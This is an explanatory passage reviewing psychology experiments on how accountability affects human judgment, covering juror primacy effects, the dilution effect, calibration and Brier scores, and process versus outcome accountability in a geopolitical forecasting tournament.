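The contrast is suggestive, but the two experiments differ in more than the kind of pressure. An exam makes students accountable too, though for correct answers rather than for their reasons. Students have also done their reading before the exam starts, which makes them a little like Tetlock and Kim's late group. Still, wanting to do well evidently doesn't make people look for reasons they might be wrong.

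### First impressions of a defendant

Tetlock had found the same pattern in a murder-trial experiment, which he published in 1983 separately from the one on political issues. *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) describes the experiment, in which some participants received the incriminating evidence first and others the evidence in the defendant's favour. Without accountability, people judged the defendant more severely if the incriminating evidence came first. Psychologists call this extra influence of early evidence a primacy effect.

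Before receiving the evidence, some participants learned that they would have to justify their judgments. The primacy effect disappeared in this group but persisted among participants who learned this after receiving the evidence. The effect of accountability was large (*f* = 0.49) by psychologists' convention, which counts anything above 0.40 as large.

The order of the evidence should not matter, so a difference in judgments between the two orders shows an error even if nobody knows whether the defendant was guilty.

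The timing also helps to show whether accountability changed people's judgments or only their answers. The gap between those who saw the incriminating evidence first and those who saw the favourable evidence first shrank only when people knew about the audience in advance. More cautious answers could also shrink the gap, by making verdicts less extreme in both groups, but people can answer cautiously just as easily if they learn about the audience after the evidence. Caution about answering therefore can't be the whole explanation. Pantazi and colleagues likewise interpret the comparison as a test of whether accountability changes how jurors process the evidence or leads them to adjust their responses afterwards.

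Tetlock and Boettger add that accountability improved participants' recall of the evidence, as it did for the regulators. In the regulators' case, accountability removed the extra weight given to late evidence, so it seems to make people use more of the evidence, wherever it comes in the sequence.

The same argument applies to participants' confidence in Tetlock and Kim's experiment. If participants lowered their confidence only to avoid looking foolish, those who learned they were accountable after seeing the evidence could have done so too. But their confidence was less appropriate than that of participants who learned beforehand.

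However, this does not quite rule out a change in reporting. A participant who remembers the two odd answers can anticipate an awkward question about them, and she might state less confidence because she fears that question, even though her private confidence is unchanged. Someone who has forgotten the odd answers has less to fear. On this explanation, the early warning would change how people read, and the audience would then change how much confidence they state. Cancelling the discussion after people had read the answers, but before they made any predictions, would help to settle this.

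### More right answers or lower confidence

Confidence can become "more appropriate" in two ways. Suppose that a participant is 75% confident on average but gets only 10 of the 16 predictions right, or 62.5%. She is overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. If she reads more carefully and so gets 12 right, the gap disappears without any change in her confidence. If she still gets 10 right but lowers her confidence to 62.5%, the gap also disappears, but now she would sound less sure to a listener.

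Tetlock and Kim's participants predicted more accurately after an early warning, so some of the improvement in their calibration may well have come from getting more answers right. Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that accountability had reduced overconfidence in the experiment by making people more aware of the complexities in others' behaviour. This description suggests that participants became less sure, but the gain in accuracy would have reduced overconfidence even if none of them had. The mediation result doesn't settle whether confidence fell, because complexity was linked to the improvements in both accuracy and calibration.

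Ruscio's *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (2000) provides better evidence that an audience can improve calibration without improving accuracy. Ruscio modelled his accountability instructions on Tetlock and Kim's but gave 112 undergraduates a harder task. Using data from a study at a veterans' hospital in Boston, they predicted how antisocial each of 100 men was on a scale from 0 to 19. For each man, the students saw between two and eight scores from a standard personality test. Some scores, such as family problems, were fairly good predictors (correlations of .34 to .43 with the antisocial behaviour score), while others, such as fears, were poor predictors (.11 to .15). Ruscio told the students which were which.

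Half the students expected to justify their strategy to other students in a taped discussion. The others learned that even the experimenter could not identify their responses. Ruscio left out a late-accountability group because earlier experiments had found that late accountability made no difference. All three experiments he cites for this are Tetlock's, so much of the evidence on timing comes from one research programme.

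To measure confidence, Ruscio asked the students to give, for each prediction, a range they were 75% sure contained the man's true score. The typical student's ranges contained it only 38% of the time. These ranges were about 3.3 points wide on average, while a statistical model's ranges had to be 9.8 points wide to contain the score 75% of the time.

Accountability made the students' ranges contain the true score more often, but only when all the personality scores they saw were good predictors. When Ruscio added poor predictors, accountable students were as overconfident as anonymous ones. The average effect across all conditions was about 0.6 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the reported F statistic. It is less certain that the benefit depends on the quality of the information, because only about 13 students saw each set of scores under each kind of instruction.

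Accountability had no effect on accuracy, so the most likely explanation is that accountable students gave wider ranges. The other possibility is that they may have corrected a constant error, such as making every prediction three points too high. This would have put more true scores inside their ranges without making the ranges wider. It also wouldn't have changed Ruscio's measure of accuracy, which was the correlation between each student's predictions and the true scores.

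The rest of Ruscio's results don't look much like the mechanism in the wedding toast example. Accountable students did not weigh the scores differently, use different strategies or apply them more consistently. Students in general also didn't know which of their predictions to doubt. The correlation between the width of a range and the size of the error was practically zero for the typical student and no higher than .25 for anyone. The audience seems to have led people to allow for more error in general, perhaps because a wide range is easier to defend. But a student who widened her ranges only to protect herself should also have widened them with poor predictors, where she had more reason to worry.

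Ruscio's task may also have left little room for improvement through more careful reading. His students had only a few labelled numbers to consider, so they were unlikely to overlook any. Their predictions typically correlated .40 with the true scores, only slightly below the .43 that a statistical formula reached in cross-validation, on cases not used to fit it. Tetlock and Kim's participants had to make sense of 16 separate answers, and a warning could plausibly help with that.

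Ruscio's students were far too confident even with an audience. The best of all 106 students whose data he analysed captured the true score 62% of the time, well below 75%.

### When a warning does not help

Pantazi and colleagues used the timing from Tetlock's murder-trial experiment to test whether accountability would help people ignore false evidence. Seventy-one psychology students in Belgium listened to two reports of armed robberies. In each report, one speaker gave 27 true statements and another gave seven that the researchers explicitly labelled as false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report and less serious in the other. Some students learned before listening that they would have to justify their judgments to the experimenter on video. Others learned this afterwards, and a control group did not expect to justify their judgments.

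All three groups judged the defendant more severely when the false statements were against him, by an average of 0.94 points on a 10-point scale. Neither early nor late accountability reduced the difference significantly. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect the size of Tetlock's, which the researchers calculated would take 27 participants.

The early warning seems to have worsened people's memory. On a scale where 0.5 means a person can't tell true statements from false ones and 1 means they can do so perfectly, the control group scored 0.91, the late group 0.88 and the early group 0.79. Students warned early were more likely to misremember true statements as false. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the students' extra effort backfired, possibly by making the false statements easier to recall.

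The memory result should be treated with some caution because it was unexpected and only just significant, with 23 or 24 students in each group. The students also heard each report only once, in under two minutes, so they could not respond to a warning by going back over the details. But accountability's failure to reduce the influence of false evidence makes sense if accountability mainly leads people to consider more of the evidence. That helps a juror who would otherwise neglect what she hears late in the trial, but it doesn't obviously help one who has to discard something she has already heard.

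Pantazi and colleagues also tested 42 professional judges but did not vary their accountability. False evidence influenced the judges about as much as it influenced the students, although judges are used to giving reasons for their decisions.

### Justifying a verdict or explaining how one reached it

The kind of explanation people expect to give may matter, as well as when they learn they must give it. In *Accountability in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Horselenberg and colleagues (2022) gave 173 participants a murder case and asked them to decide whether the defendant was guilty and explain their decision. Some had to justify the decision, others had to explicate it, and others followed instructions based on falsification, which means testing a theory by looking for evidence against it. A control group received minimal instructions.

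The researchers based the instructions to justify and explicate on Dutch and German law (Maegherman, 2023, *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*). A Dutch judge's written reasons must contain evidence that could reasonably support the decision, but they don't have to describe what the judge actually considered. A German judge must explain how she selected and evaluated the evidence, and must also discuss facts that point to a version of events she rejected.

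Participants who had to explicate their decision or try to falsify the case for guilt used more exonerating evidence in their explanations than the control group did, but those who had to justify their decision did not. Participants received their instructions before reading the case file, and they also expected a panel of professional judges to review their decision. This apparently included the control group, so the experiment compared different kinds of early accountability and didn't test whether having to justify a verdict is better than not being accountable at all. The result for justification is therefore not strong evidence against the idea that early accountability makes people more self-critical.

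The Maastricht study shows that asking people for reasons does not necessarily make them discuss the other side. They can justify a conviction by listing the evidence of guilt, much as people do when they bolster a position they have already taken. Tetlock's participants may have expected tougher questions from a live discussion than the Maastricht participants expected from a panel reading their text.

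The groups' views of the defendant's guilt did not differ significantly, even though the explicate and falsify groups cited more evidence of his innocence. Their instructions practically called for such evidence, so they may have cited it only because they were told to. Maegherman and colleagues also found that people who cited more exonerating evidence were more likely to acquit, but people who had already decided to acquit could easily have cited that evidence to support their decision. They conclude that the evidence people consider may differ from the evidence they use to account for a decision. A reader who saw only the written explanations could think the German-style group was less sure of the defendant's guilt, although the group's verdicts suggest that it was not.

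An experiment by O'Brien, which Maegherman also describes, suggests that asking people to criticise their own view can change more than how they explain it. O'Brien had some participants name a prime suspect partway through a case file, and their later reasoning was more biased than that of people who had not named anyone. Thinking of reasons why their suspect might be innocent countered this bias, even though they had already named the suspect, but thinking of other possible culprits did not. Tetlock believes people criticise their own views in roughly this way, without being asked, when they expect to face a stranger.

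## Accountable judges swayed by irrelevant details

In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, an early warning improved participants' calibration, probably because they paid attention to answers they would otherwise have neglected. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that the same attention would do harm if most of the facts were useless. Their 1989 experiment concerns the dilution effect, the tendency of irrelevant facts to make people's predictions less extreme. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981. People who learned only how many hours a week a student studied made confident guesses about his grades. Those who also learned irrelevant details, such as how many plants he kept, guessed closer to the average.

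### Why irrelevant facts should change nothing

Suppose that 50 of a college's 100 students get good grades and 50 get poor ones. Thirty of those with good grades study long hours, but only 10 of those with poor grades do. Of the 40 who study long hours, 30 get good grades, so someone who knows only that a student studies long hours should be 75% confident that the student gets good grades.

Now she learns that he plays tennis. If half of the hard-working students in each group play tennis, this leaves 15 good students and 5 poor ones, and 15 out of 20 is still 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the starting odds by how many times likelier each fact is under one hypothesis than under the other:

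1 × 3 × 1 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%.

Dropping to 65% would be a mistake, though it sounds modest. Odds of 65 to 35 are about 1.86 to 1, so she would be treating tennis as if it were 1.6 times as common among the poor students. Over many such cases, her average Brier score would worsen from 0.1875 to 0.1975.

### Predicting Robert's grades

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful, his friends thought him honest, he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. A third group read facts that conflicted with his study hours, such as that the Robert who studied 31 hours found most of his courses boring. A fourth read facts that matched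 his study hours. The researchers told everyone that the information might not be useful, and that if they thought it was useless, they should predict the college average of about 3.0.

A second task had the same structure. The students rated how likely a therapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. The relevant facts included violent fantasies and a drinking problem, and the irrelevant ones included an IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing.

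To choose the irrelevant facts, the researchers asked 45 other students to rate a long list and kept only those that at least 80% thought had no value for the prediction. Another 15 judged the chosen facts together and also found them useless. A further 40 confirmed that the facts did not suggest an average student, for whom a prediction near 3.0 would have been reasonable. These careful checks seem to have left out the study hours. A few games of tennis a month might be uninformative in general but still reveal something about a person who also studies 31 hours a week.

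Before reading anything, the accountable students learned that researchers would interview them afterwards about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. They also signed a form allowing a tape recording. The other students learned that even the experimenter could not trace their answers. Everyone then had five minutes to write down their thoughts before making a prediction.

The table shows how far the average prediction was from the midpoint, in either direction.

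| Facts given | Grades, anonymous | Grades, accountable | Abuse, anonymous | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With opposing facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved the anonymous students' predictions 45% of the way back to the average for grades and 38% of the way for child abuse. They moved the accountable students' predictions 82% of the way for both. When irrelevant details about tennis and cheerfulness were added to Robert's description, accountable students predicted almost the same grades whether he studied 31 hours or 3.

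The agreement between the tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported statistics imply that the same 160 students did both. Each combination of audience, facts and direction had only 10 students.

### Caution in the confidence ratings

Accountable students evidently used whatever information the researchers gave them. Tetlock and Boettger designed the experiment to test whether accountable people simply avoid extreme predictions because these are harder to defend. Such caution should keep predictions near the midpoint whatever people have read, but accountable students' predictions were as extreme as anonymous students' when both had only the relevant facts. When both had supporting facts, accountable students' predictions were more extreme, significantly so for child abuse.

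Accountable students were also poor at telling useful facts from useless ones. Anonymous students ended up 0.15 from the midpoint after learning that David had many close friends and volunteered at a school, but 1.45 from it after learning about his IQ and his back. For accountable students the difference was small, with distances of 0.25 and 0.45. Accountable students' written thoughts about Robert were nearly as complex when the extra facts were irrelevant (an average of 2.10 on the 7-point scale) as when they were contradictory (2.25).

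Accountable students were less confident in their predictions about Robert (4.39 against 4.71) and about David (4.42 against 4.71), although the second difference falls just short of statistical significance in a two-sided test. Tetlock and Boettger report no sign that this drop depended on which facts the students had read. By their reasoning, general caution would lower confidence whatever the facts. The accountable students may have thought harder about Robert and also protected themselves when asked how sure they were. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference in the drop between the sets of facts.

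### What the students made of tennis

The written thoughts suggest how irrelevant facts influenced the students' judgments. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another thought that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third decided that someone who plays sports must have a lot of energy, which would help. Tetlock and Boettger describe the accountable students as overinterpreting thin evidence, "often to the point of implausibility".

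Preemptive self-criticism goes wrong when the details are irrelevant. A student who expects an interview may imagine being asked what she made of Robert's two-month relationships. "Nothing" feels like a careless answer, so she finds a meaning for them. If Robert studies 31 hours, she treats his supposed instability as a reason to lower her prediction, and if he studies 3 hours, she treats his supposed energy as a reason to raise it. Looking for facts that don't fit her first impression would have helped her in Tetlock and Kim's task, where such facts could improve her predictions.

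Students who wrote more complex thoughts about the irrelevant facts made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −.46 in both tasks. Among students given supporting facts, those who wrote more complex thoughts tended to make more extreme predictions, though not significantly. Adjusting for complexity weakened the link between accountability and dilution but did not remove it, so complex thought explains at most part of that link.

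An older explanation, from Nisbett and colleagues, is that people predict by resemblance, which doesn't require them to find any meaning in the tennis. A student who studies 3 hours a week resembles the typical failing student, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants resembles him less. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the result then depends on which irrelevant facts the researcher picks. Facts that fit the stereotype of a failing student could make the prediction more extreme, even if they are as useless as the tennis.

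Dilution also occurs in moral judgments. *The moral dilution effect* reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged both good and bad people less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details. The effect of accountability on dilution is less certain. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that earlier studies of auditors had found dilution, but that accountability did not change its size.

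### Whether the experimenter would mention it for no reason

The students may have been right to use the detail about tennis. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to say only what is relevant. Lee (2006), in *Gricean Charity*, argues that participants reasonably extend this expectation to experiments. Participants usually can't ask what a question means, and the experimenter is often a professor or graduate student with more authority and knowledge than they have. A student who reads that Robert is cheerful may well conclude that someone who knows about grades thinks this is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection themselves and accepted that expecting an interview could strengthen participants' impression that the experimenter wanted them to use all the information.

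However, this objection is incomplete, because believing that a fact matters is no reason to move towards the average without some idea of which way the fact points. If the student in the Bayesian example thinks tennis is equally likely to be a good sign or an equally strong bad sign, the two possibilities cancel out and she should stay at 75%. To justify 65%, she has to suspect that the experimenter mentioned tennis because it counts against the long hours, or that the hours must be weak evidence if he felt the need to add anything. Either suspicion is possible, but both assume more than that tennis is relevant.

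Grice's theory can also be tested, because people should drop the assumption of relevance once they learn that it doesn't hold. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996), in *The dilution effect: Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?*, varied whether participants were accountable and whether they could assume that the facts were relevant. When participants could not assume relevance, the accountable ones no longer diluted their predictions, but the unaccountable ones still did.

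Accountable people could ignore useless facts if they had been given a reason to think the facts might be useless, so much of their extra dilution in 1989 was probably an effort to do what the experimenter seemed to want. This conversational explanation does not fit the unaccountable participants, who kept diluting even when given the same reason to doubt the facts. The explanation is at least compatible with how Ruscio's accountable students behaved. They knew which scores were poor predictors and gave them no more weight than the anonymous students did.

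Later researchers disagreed about how much of the ordinary dilution effect comes from the rules of conversation. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for their conclusion. He also pointed out that auditors show the effect, even though they often deal with facts that nobody chose to tell them, or with clients who may be trying to deceive them. Igou replied in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), but did not persuade him.

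Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, had witnesses supply the facts, so that they would not seem to come from the experimenter. They gave online participants a summary of a Paris court case about a fatal assault and analysed the answers of 185 of them. The relevant testimony was that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs. The irrelevant testimony was that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. Participants' average belief that he had committed the assault rose by 7.4 percentage points after the relevant testimony alone, but fell by 1.4 points after both.

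The witness who described the clothes was also unreliable, so participants may have been reacting to her and not to what she said. When Madsen and colleagues gave other participants the same facts without naming a source, belief rose by 9.3 points with the relevant facts alone and by 4.8 with the relevant and irrelevant facts together. But these two groups ended at almost the same level of belief, 69.9% and 69.2%, and differed mainly in where they had started. Using witnesses also doesn't fully remove the conversational explanation, since a juror may assume that a lawyer had a reason for calling a witness to describe the clothes.

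### Less extreme and better calibrated

Robert was fictional, so nobody can check the predictions against his grades. The case for calling dilution an error depends on the added facts being irrelevant, not on the original predictions being right. For a Robert who studied 31 hours, anonymous students who knew only the study hours guessed roughly 3.58, and accountable students who also read about the tennis guessed about 3.11. If students who study 31 hours really average 3.3, the diluted guess is closer.

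Moderation can even produce perfect calibration by accident. Someone who overrates long study hours might be 85% confident in cases where 75% is right. If irrelevant facts lower her confidence to 75%, her average Brier score improves from 0.1975 to 0.1875, although she has learned nothing about study hours and has only made a second mistake that cancels the first. A researcher who looked only at her calibration would conclude that she had become a better judge.

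This accidental benefit would disappear if the descriptions varied in length. Suppose a judge correctly gives a student 75% when she knows only the relevant facts, but 65% when she also reads about the student's tennis and plants. She would rank a student with a long description who deserves 75% below one with a short description who deserves 70%. Lowering all her figures wouldn't correct that ranking, because her confidence depends partly on how much somebody chose to tell her.

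## Forecasters answerable for their method or their results

The accountable students who predicted Robert's grades expected an interview about what kinds of information people use. Nobody was going to check whether their predictions were right. The same was true of most of the experiments so far, and it may explain some of what went wrong. A student who expects her prediction to be scored for accuracy has more reason to ask whether tennis affects grades at all.

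Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process and outcome accountability in two experiments in which people judged other people's attitudes. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, report that process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second, but did not improve overall accuracy. It also made people use irrelevant information more often. Outcome accountability seems to have done some harm, since Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, cite the same experiments as evidence that it dampens complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability added pressure without any guidance.

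Better calibration does not always improve overall accuracy, because the Brier score also depends on discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone might answer 40 questions, giving 90% on 20 of them and getting 18 right, then giving 60% on the other 20 and getting 8 right. Her Brier score would be 0.185. If process accountability made her perfectly calibrated but slightly worse at discrimination, she might give 85% on 20 questions and get 17 right, and 45% on the other 20 and get 9 right. Her score would then be 0.1875, practically the same.

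The gain may also have been too small to show up in overall accuracy. Either way, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found each of the two benefits only once, which is weaker evidence than if they had found the same benefit again.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Laboratory experiments usually last one session and give people little chance to learn from their mistakes. Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months, during the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their 1,850 volunteers, mostly American men with degrees, could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities, could write down their reasons, and could update each forecast until the question closed.

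All the forecasters first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. It taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened, to adjust their forecasts as time passed, and to review their mistakes. The researchers then told each forecaster what they would have to answer for.

The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy. These forecasters were free to ignore the course and received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, opening news stories and including links in written reasons. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment read the written reasons, with names and probabilities removed, and rated how useful they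 were and how well they applied the course. The researchers told the process group that bad luck could not lower this score. A hybrid group was accountable for both accuracy and process, with equal weight.

Chang and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and someone who always says fifty-fifty scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast. The last column gives the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

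| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the average forecast | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

Both the outcome and hybrid groups did significantly better than the process group. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters. Those in the process group scored only about 0.02 worse than those in the outcome group, and the difference was not significant when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and result instead of its square. Averaging may have widened the gap. It cancels out mistakes that vary from person to person but not mistakes that people share, and people who follow the same guidelines may share more of them.

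Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, while people were learning the task, and outcome accountability to produce more accurate forecasts in the long run. Only the second prediction was correct. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones.

The researchers' explanation is that people who answer for results can experiment and keep whatever works, while people who answer for process stick to accepted practice. A simpler possibility is that seeing their scores may have helped the outcome group. That group regularly received scores on the measure later used to compare the groups. The process group could see how each question had turned out but got no detailed breakdown of its Brier scores until the season ended. The hybrid group, which got both kinds of score,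 did about as well as the outcome group in the individual comparisons, as one would expect if seeing the scores mattered more than answering for them.

More people also dropped out of the process group. Among forecasters who worked alone, the dropout rate was 22% in the process group and 14% in the outcome group. How this affects the comparison depends on whether the better or the worse forecasters dropped out.

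### Convincing reasons and accurate forecasts

The outside forecasters who rated the written reasons could also change their own forecasts. They did so 10.6% of the time after reading reasons from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. When they changed a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the reasons came from.

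The forecasters held accountable for their reasoning wrote the most convincing reasons and made the least accurate forecasts. Their readers benefited, but a reader who chose whose probabilities to trust by the quality of the reasons would have picked the wrong group.

In all three groups, forecasters who said they applied what the course taught more often were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to apply it, did worst. Perhaps careful people tend to follow guidelines and also forecast well. If so, rewarding others for following guidelines won't make them careful.

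Chang and colleagues think that the best form of accountability depends on the task. In most earlier experiments, people who gathered and analysed information in the recommended way could expect to do well. World politics involves more luck, and a rule that worked last year may stop working. The tournament also made it unusually easy to learn from results, because it had more than 130 questions, each with a clear answer. This could plausibly reconcile the tournament with Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, but the researchers studied only one environment, and the evidence that the environment matters comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Chang and colleagues also concede that a better way of scoring process might have produced better forecasts.

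They report a much larger gap between accountable and unaccountable forecasters, with scores of 0.282 and 0.411. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups used a separate platform and the article describes their assignment as random in one place and not random in another. The unaccountable forecasters also received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably didn't matter much, since a group of outcome-accountable forecasters did just as well without it, but the lack of feedback might have mattered. In their chapter on accountability systems, Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration.

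Chang and colleagues did not separate calibration from discrimination, so these scores don't show how accountability affected stated confidence. The outcome group may have chosen more appropriate probabilities, been better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or both.

### Explaining judgments about poisonous bugs

Hoffmann and colleagues ran a more controlled test of how process accountability affects thinking. Participants saw pictures of bugs that differed in their legs, antennae, wings and spots. They estimated how toxic each bug was and had to learn from experience how these features related to toxicity.

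People can approach such a task in two ways. They can work out a rule, giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, or they can remember similar bugs and estimate a similar toxicity. In the first experiment, with 144 participants, the features multiplied each other's effects, which makes a simple adding rule inaccurate and favours memory. In the second, with 110 participants, toxicity was a plain weighted sum:

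toxicity = 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*,

where each letter stands for one feature, scored from 0 to 5. Here a rule works well.

The researchers expected that people who had to justify their judgments would weigh and combine the features more thoroughly, and so rely more on rules. They therefore predicted that justification would hurt performance in the first experiment and help it in the second.

Participants made 250 training judgments and learned the correct answer after each. Those in the justification group had to explain 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. In the first experiment, they had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher the more closely the other person reproduced their judgments. Participants then judged new bugs without feedback.

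Neither prediction came true. In the final test, the justification group's typical error was 6.2 points in both experiments, compared with 5.5 in the first and 5.8 in the second for people who never had to explain anything. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the first experiment's test results were five to six times more likely if justification made no difference than if it did. The second experiment's results were about 11 times more likely if justification made no difference than if it improved accuracy.

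They also fitted a mathematical model of each strategy to every participant's judgments. In the second experiment, the rule model best described 78% of the justification group and 87% of the control group, so the justification group relied on rules slightly less, if anything.

These results count against the idea that any need to justify oneself makes people think in a more rule-based way, but they don't rule out an effect of a more demanding audience. The participants explained only about one judgment in twelve, to someone they never met. They also earned money for accuracy on every training judgment, so even the control group was in a sense answerable for outcomes.

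De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga had found in three experiments that process accountability led to more accurate judgments than outcome accountability in tasks like the second task above. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that if process accountability is no better than no accountability, outcome accountability may have been making people less accurate. Such an effect is hard to reconcile with the tournament, unless pressure for results does harm in a short session and becomes useful over months of feedback.

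Having to justify a judgment did lower participants' confidence in it. After each judgment, participants estimated how far they were from the correct answer, and they expected to be further off when they had just explained their judgment. The difference was a little over 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment. The effect was gone by the next judgment. A third group in the first experiment broke their estimates down into the contribution of each feature without having to justify anything, and their confidence did not drop.

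These participants learned that they had to explain their estimates only after giving them, so the explanation could not have changed the estimates. Explaining seems to have made them notice how little they could say to support their answers. Here, explaining lowered confidence, while the expectation of having to explain, which was present throughout, had no clear effect.

The brief doubt was probably warranted. In the final test of the first experiment, the justification group expected to be off by 3.3 points on average, well below their typical error of 6.2. The 6.2 figure gives extra weight to large errors, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

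### How sure the scored forecasters were

The tournament does show how closely confidence can match accuracy when people know that somebody will score their forecasts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people from its first three years. Forecasters' confidence, measured as the probability they gave to the answer they considered most likely, averaged 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap was about two percentage points, compared with nine in a review of earlier research that the paper cites.

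The forecasters gave an answer a probability of 100% in about 8% of forecasts. Only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence.

The scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *r*. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, she should expect to score

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

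A forecaster penalized by the squared error of her forecast does best by reporting the probability she believes (*r* = *p*). If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting either 50% or 90%, so she loses as much by understating her confidence as by overstating it by the same amount. Honest reporting is not guaranteed to be the best strategy with an ordinary audience, because a boss, for example, may well forgive a forecaster who said 50% whatever happens.

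Even in this tournament, forecasters had an audience, because public leaderboards ranked them. A forecaster who wants to come first may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts than by reporting her beliefs. Moore and colleagues found that overconfident extreme forecasts were especially common early in the period when a question was open, and they compared these forecasters to batters swinging for a home run.

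The forecasters' good calibration is still not evidence that accountability improves calibration, because the researchers scored everyone and so had no unscored group for comparison. The forecasters were also educated volunteers who often spent hours a week on the task, and the website made them assign a probability to every possible answer. Any of these conditions could have improved their calibration.

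Moore and colleagues varied whether people had an hour of training and whether they worked alone or in online teams of about 15.

| Condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

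The training warned people about overconfidence, and it worked mostly by lowering their confidence. Teams come closer to a test of accountability, because members knew that teammates could read and challenge their forecasts. But team members were slightly more confident than people working alone. They were less overconfident only because they were right more often, most likely because they shared information. If having teammates as an audience made anyone more cautious, some other effect of teamwork outweighed it.

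### Blame for missed threats and false alarms

Intelligence analysts also make forecasts, but their audience doesn't judge them by a Brier score. Critics blamed American agencies for failing to connect pieces of evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for warnings, which produces false alarms. When critics object to these, the agency raises its threshold until it misses another threat.

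In an invented example, an agency monitors foreign governments, half of which are about to collapse. On its scale of warning signs, the unstable governments score one standard deviation higher on average than the stable ones. If the agency sets a high threshold for issuing a warning, it might catch 50% of the unstable governments and raise false alarms about 16% of the stable ones. After a scandal over a missed collapse, it lowers the threshold and catches 84%, but also raises false alarms about 50% of the stable ones. Its analysts are no better at reading the signs. If they improved enough to double the gap between the two groups' average scores, they could catch 84% of the unstable governments while raising false alarms about only 16% of the stable ones.

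Moving the threshold is sometimes reasonable. If missing a threat does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, it makes sense to act when the probability of the threat is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). When a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Tetlock and Mellers mention the position attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much, which would imply that a miss is 99 times as harmful.

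The analyst could report a 10% chance of an attack and let the government decide whether that is enough to act on. But if she expects to be blamed for any attack she called unlikely, she may report 40%. If the last scandal was a false alarm, she may report 3%. A reader who sees her figure rise from 3% to 40% can't tell whether she has new evidence or is reacting to a different kind of criticism. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want agencies to separate judgments of probability from judgments about which errors are worse, and to measure accuracy in ways that both political parties accept in advance.

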